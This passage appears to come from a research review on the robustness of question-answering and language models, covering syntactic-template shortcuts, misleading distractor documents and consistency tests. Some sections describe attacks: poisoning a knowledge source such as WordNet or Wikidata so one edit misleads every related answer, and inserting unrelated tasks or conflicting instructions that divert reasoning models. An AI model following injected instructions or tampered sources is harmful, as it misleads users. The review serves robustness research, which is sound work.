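A system that tolerates random errors in 5% of entries may still fail when an attacker chooses which 5% to corrupt. If a judgement depends on two entries, both stay intact about 90% of the time (0.95²) when 5% of entries are corrupted at random, and 64% of the time (0.8²) when 20% are. An attacker who knows which entries matter needs to corrupt only one of them. The test set also has 639 examples, too few to detect a small drop in performance reliably.

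### What carries over to question answering

These results show that accuracy with a knowledge source does not prove that a model uses it sensibly. A question-answering experiment should therefore test the model with a corrupted source as well as with no source. The sizes of the losses do not carry over to extractive models, because CommonsenseQA's questions need facts that are not in the text, while an extractive model finds its answer in the passage and uses outside knowledge mainly to locate the right sentence.

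Which kind of corruption matters also depends on the model. The Knowledge Aided Reader receives only the positions of connected words, so renaming WordNet's relations would have no effect if the model still followed the same ones, but changing which words they connect could. For a model with synonym and antonym flags, relabeling an antonym as a synonym could make a distractor appear to match the question.

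### Editing the passage and editing the source

Let $f_K$ be a model that uses knowledge source *K*. An attacker who can edit only the passage can choose a different alteration *p′* for every question, so the lowest average score is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D}\min_{p'}v\big((p',q,a),f_K\big)$$

An attacker who can edit only the source must choose one altered version *K′* for all questions:

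$$\min_{K'}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D}v\big((p,q,a),f_{K'}\big)$$

The first attacker can tailor each attack but can exploit only the gaps and errors already in the database. The second could delete the antonym link between "domestic" and "foreign", or list the two words as synonyms. One such edit could affect every passage that contains those words.

An attack on the knowledge source leaves the passage unchanged, and a person can still find the answer in it. Checking the passage would therefore not reveal the attack, but checking the source might. A system with a fixed copy of WordNet is exposed only if someone tampers with that copy, but one that regularly imports a publicly editable source such as Wikidata could import a malicious edit along with the other data.

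An attacker who can change both the passage and the parser's output or knowledge source could first remove the relation that would help the model recognize a distractor, then add that distractor to the passage. AddSent, random label errors and altered graphs each test only part of this attack.

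## Tests on large language models without explicit features

Large language models normally receive only text, without part-of-speech tags, parse trees or WordNet links, but they still learn much of a language's grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of at least 90% on 115 of 128 sets of sentences that test constructions such as number agreement. A model can use this knowledge to work out what a question means, or it can use the form of a sentence as a shortcut.

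### Sentence patterns tied to one subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models use grammar as a clue to a question's topic. The paper represents grammar with syntactic templates, which are sequences of part-of-speech tags that occur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The researchers use the tags to write and sort sentences, but the models never receive them.

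A template *t* can become a misleading clue when it is much more common in one subject area *d* than in the training data as a whole:

$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

If geography questions usually have one grammatical form, a model can recognise them by that form alone. It may then answer a food question with the same form by naming a country. In one example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same part-of-speech tags as one asking where Paris is.

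To control this association, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 sentences from facts in Wikipedia. Each sentence links two things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each type of link has its own template, with deliberately neutral wording that never mentions countries or genres. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on these sentences and then asked the models to complete new ones.

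The test used five variants of each prompt. This table shows them for the country template.

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | the words, but not the tags or meaning | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | key words become their opposites, with the same tags | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
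| Disfluent | random words with the same tags | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | the grammar, but not the meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

Each variant appeared in two versions, one using the template the model had learned for that type of link and the other using a template from a different area. The table shows the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models.

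| Model size | Template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | familiar | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 billion | another area's | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | familiar | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | another area's | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | familiar | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
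| 13 billion | another area's | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another area, so greater size did not remove the dependence on syntax. The model also did as well on antonym prompts as on synonym prompts. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

The experiment shows that a model can learn sentence form as a clue to which fact it should supply, but not that it would prefer this clue to a clearly worded question. The wording of the prompts is neutral, so sentence form is the main clue. When a prompt about Catalonia used the template for stating what type of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain", which is a sensible way to complete the sentence given its training.

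The antonym prompts are also a weak test of meaning. In the country example, "have" becomes "lack" and "association" becomes "detachment". The two changes largely cancel out, because lacking a detachment from something is close to having an association with it.

The sequence of tags was not enough by itself either. The largest model completed only 13% of the disfluent prompts correctly, although they keep that sequence. The synonym and antonym prompts also keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a", so the models may have responded to a partly fixed phrase rather than an abstract pattern. The largest model still scored 0.84 when a paraphrase changed the grammar but kept the meaning.

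### Testing models after their training

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. They took prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks in which each task has a fixed set of templates. Nobody outside the company knows which templates a closed model saw in training, so the researchers tried each input with every template and called a template familiar if the model answered correctly. They then reworded the familiar and unfamiliar prompts and tested the model again.

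The table shows accuracy on the synonym versions for two tasks, classifying the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Sentiment, familiar | Sentiment, unfamiliar | Entailment, familiar | Entailment, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
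| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o lost 33 points on sentiment and 23 on entailment. Llama-4-Maverick's entailment score changed little in any variant. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the examples instead of relying on their form.

The method probably exaggerates the drops. It counts a template as familiar when the model has just answered correctly with it, and a close rewording of a successful prompt will tend to succeed too, whatever the reason for the first success. The unfamiliar group contains only prompts the model has already failed. Some difference between the groups would therefore appear even if the model had never learned to associate a template with a subject.

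The samples may also be very small. GPT-4o's four sentiment scores with familiar templates all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 16, and the four with unfamiliar templates match whole numbers out of 14. If those were the sample sizes, the 95% margin of error on the 33-point drop would be about 34 points. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

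Individual answers do show models overlooking a change in meaning. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, GPT-4o-mini ignored "not" and answered the usual version of the question, replying that the attitude was positive. Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of overstability in BERT.

### A question form learned from 250 examples

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that ordinary training can teach such a shortcut. The paper examines Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published all its training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The correct response is to say that the person did not invent it.

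Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims phrased like the false-invention questions in its training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not. To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these questions. Models denied fewer true facts when they were trained on fewer false-invention questions, or when questions about real inventions, with correct answers, were added. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

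This experiment changes only the training data, so it shows that the examples caused the error. It does not separate the effect of grammar from that of wording, because the questions share the words "When did" and "invent" as well as their structure.

A familiar layout can have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which usually call for very short answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average, often giving a single word instead of working through the problem, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training, hardly changed.

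Murray and colleagues found related errors in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct result. Since these models' training data is private, the cause is less certain. The researchers also used an automated search for failures, so their results do not show how often users would see one.

### Text that resembles an answer

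These experiments change the prompt's form. AddSent instead tests whether a model can find the right evidence when other text looks relevant, and recent studies of language models test this with whole documents.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of text to questions from 11 datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and "hard negatives", which a language model wrote to resemble material relevant to the question. None of the added text contains instructions for the model being tested.

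Two of the datasets, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, ask questions that require facts from several documents. They are the closest to reading comprehension.

| Model | Added text | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | random document | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hard negative | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | random document | 41.0 | 69.0 |
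| DeepSeek-R1 | hard negative | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | none | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | random document | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | hard negative | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Random documents barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but hard negatives lowered it by about 50 points, so a document's resemblance to the question mattered a great deal for this model. The other models did not show this pattern. On MultihopRAG, for example, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score much more than hard negatives did.

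The study's largest reported drop, 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, should be read with more caution because Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. One task's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 and pulled the average down. With an arithmetic mean, the drop would be about 45%.

They also report that accuracy falls as models write longer reasoning in the presence of distractors. The longer reasoning may not cause the errors, since models may write more on harder questions. Training that rewarded a small Qwen3 model for identifying useful information raised its average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 33.4, but its score on each of the two reading datasets rose by only three points.

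In MisleadQA, Wang and colleagues found that when the correct fact was also present, hard negatives often misled models only if they made false statements about the right subject, not if they just looked relevant. These false statements misled the models in 38.1% of cases when they came before the correct fact and in 3.9% when they came after it.

True but off-target statements were much more harmful when the correct fact was absent, especially those about a different thing with the same name, which misled the models in 73.6% of cases. In a separate task, the models identified only 62.4% of a sample of off-target statements as inapplicable. Recognising the mismatch helped, but the statements they identified still led them to the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

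Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only applicable information and otherwise decline to answer. When the models were given only an off-target statement, the intended wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, mostly because the models declined far more often. When the correct fact was present, the instruction also reduced correct answers from 98.8% to 93.8%, a drop similar to that from SQuAD 2.0 training.

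Stronger models from earlier years were also vulnerable to misleading text. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added fake paragraphs that followed an alternative chain of reasoning. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. Cost limited the test to 250 questions.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave models a search tool and put one false article at the top of the results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could run more searches and read other sources. Human accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Unlike AddSent, this test measures how well models judge sources as well as how well they read, because the article states something false.

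A brief search found no AddSent results for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, although some may exist. The most recent AddSent experiments found were in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, which uses a much smaller ELECTRA model. Among recent tests, MisleadQA has the distractors most similar in form to AddSent's, but its six models have 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with reasoning turned off.

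### Text that gives an instruction

Other studies add text containing instructions to the model, but an AddSent distractor contains none. A model could therefore ignore every instruction in a passage and still answer "Jeff Dean" when the correct answer is "John Elway".

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems and logic puzzles, into prompts, along with instructions that conflicted with the user's request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust model they tested, while DeepSeek-R1 often abandoned the original task. The larger of two Qwen3 models was generally less robust than the smaller one. Even simple arithmetic could divert some models.

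Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested models with harmless remarks instead of deliberate attacks. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, asks a model to translate, edit or otherwise process a text that contains leftover notes such as "Output as JSON". The model should treat the notes as part of the text. Like the Wikipedia edits that Wu and colleagues studied, such remarks could occur without an attacker, but a language model wrote the test examples.

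Each text contains three distracting remarks. A response passes only if it completes the main task, follows none of the remarks and has the correct format. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate of Qwen3 models fell from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion.

Turning on reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use their whole network for every word, but raised the scores of three models that activate only part of a larger network at a time. Su and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate the effects of this design and of size. Leading commercial models generally did better, but none resisted all the remarks.

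To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. They compared the perplexity of responses that followed the remarks with that of correct responses:

$$\mathrm{RMR} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{distracted}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{correct}}}$$

A higher ratio means that the distracted response is less plausible to the model than the correct one. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model. But the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the distracted responses, while Gemini 3 Pro generated the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models may write more like the 235-billion-parameter model, which would lower the ratio even if they were no more likely to follow the remarks.

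Training reduced the weakness. Su and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for completing the main task and ignoring the remarks. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% with the task and text in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% with the task in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's general instructions.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) found a similar trend with misleading worked examples. Larger Qwen3 models generally learned better from examples but were worse at resisting misleading ones, so being good at following patterns can hurt a model when the pattern is wrong. These results do not show that larger models are worse at reading comprehension, because resisting an instruction or a bad example is a different task from choosing between two possible answers.

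### Consistency in the newest models

The most recent models are very accurate on easy questions but not perfectly consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter details. The kind of task stays the same, but the correct answer may change. The test adds no distractor passages.

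Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that four answers drawn at random for each question in a group would all be correct:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question *j*. The measure is strict. If a model answers three questions correctly every time and misses the fourth once in six attempts, its score for the group is only one third.

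GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and scored 92.4% on the strict measure. The average for the top five models was 85.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have gotten all 16 attempts in a group right only about 70% of the time, so its errors clustered on particular questions.

Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on one question, which accounted for 78 failures, compared with 11 in total for the other three. Small changes can therefore expose a shared difficulty, even when reviewers judge the task unchanged.

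Much of this difficulty comes from images rather than language. Errors in interpreting images made up 73% of wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only groups. In 8% of wrong answers, the model responded to a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, as when it gave the usual solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors are the ones most like overstability in reading comprehension.

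Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions. They also used a language model to classify the errors, which makes the 8% figure approximate.

False details in questions caused much larger drops in a test of slightly older models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) changed one fact in questions about current news, such as who did something or when it happened. Four models scored 88% to 96% on normal questions. With the false details, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. The models had to reject the premise or recover the true facts, so the test measured more than attention to wording.

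### Why these tests do not measure explicit features

None of these experiments compares the same model with and without linguistic features in its input. Shaib and colleagues used a tagger to write their prompts, but the models received only the resulting words, so a tagging error could make a test prompt less suitable without giving a model a wrong tag. The experiments therefore don't measure the risk of an attacker causing a parser or database to give a model wrong features.

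These tests show that a model can learn a shortcut based on sentence form even without being given tags or parse trees. OLMo-2 learned one from artificial data, and Tülu 3 learned one from a small part of its ordinary training data. In both cases, the form may have included fixed words as well as grammar.

The experiments leave open whether explicit features would strengthen such a shortcut, weaken it or make no difference.

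Researchers could train three copies of one language model on the same passages and questions, one with correct parse labels, one with the same labels in random order, and one with no labels. Running AddSent on all three would show whether the information in the labels changed the model's vulnerability. Comparing the copy given shuffled labels with the copy given none would show how much of any change came only from making the input longer and less familiar.
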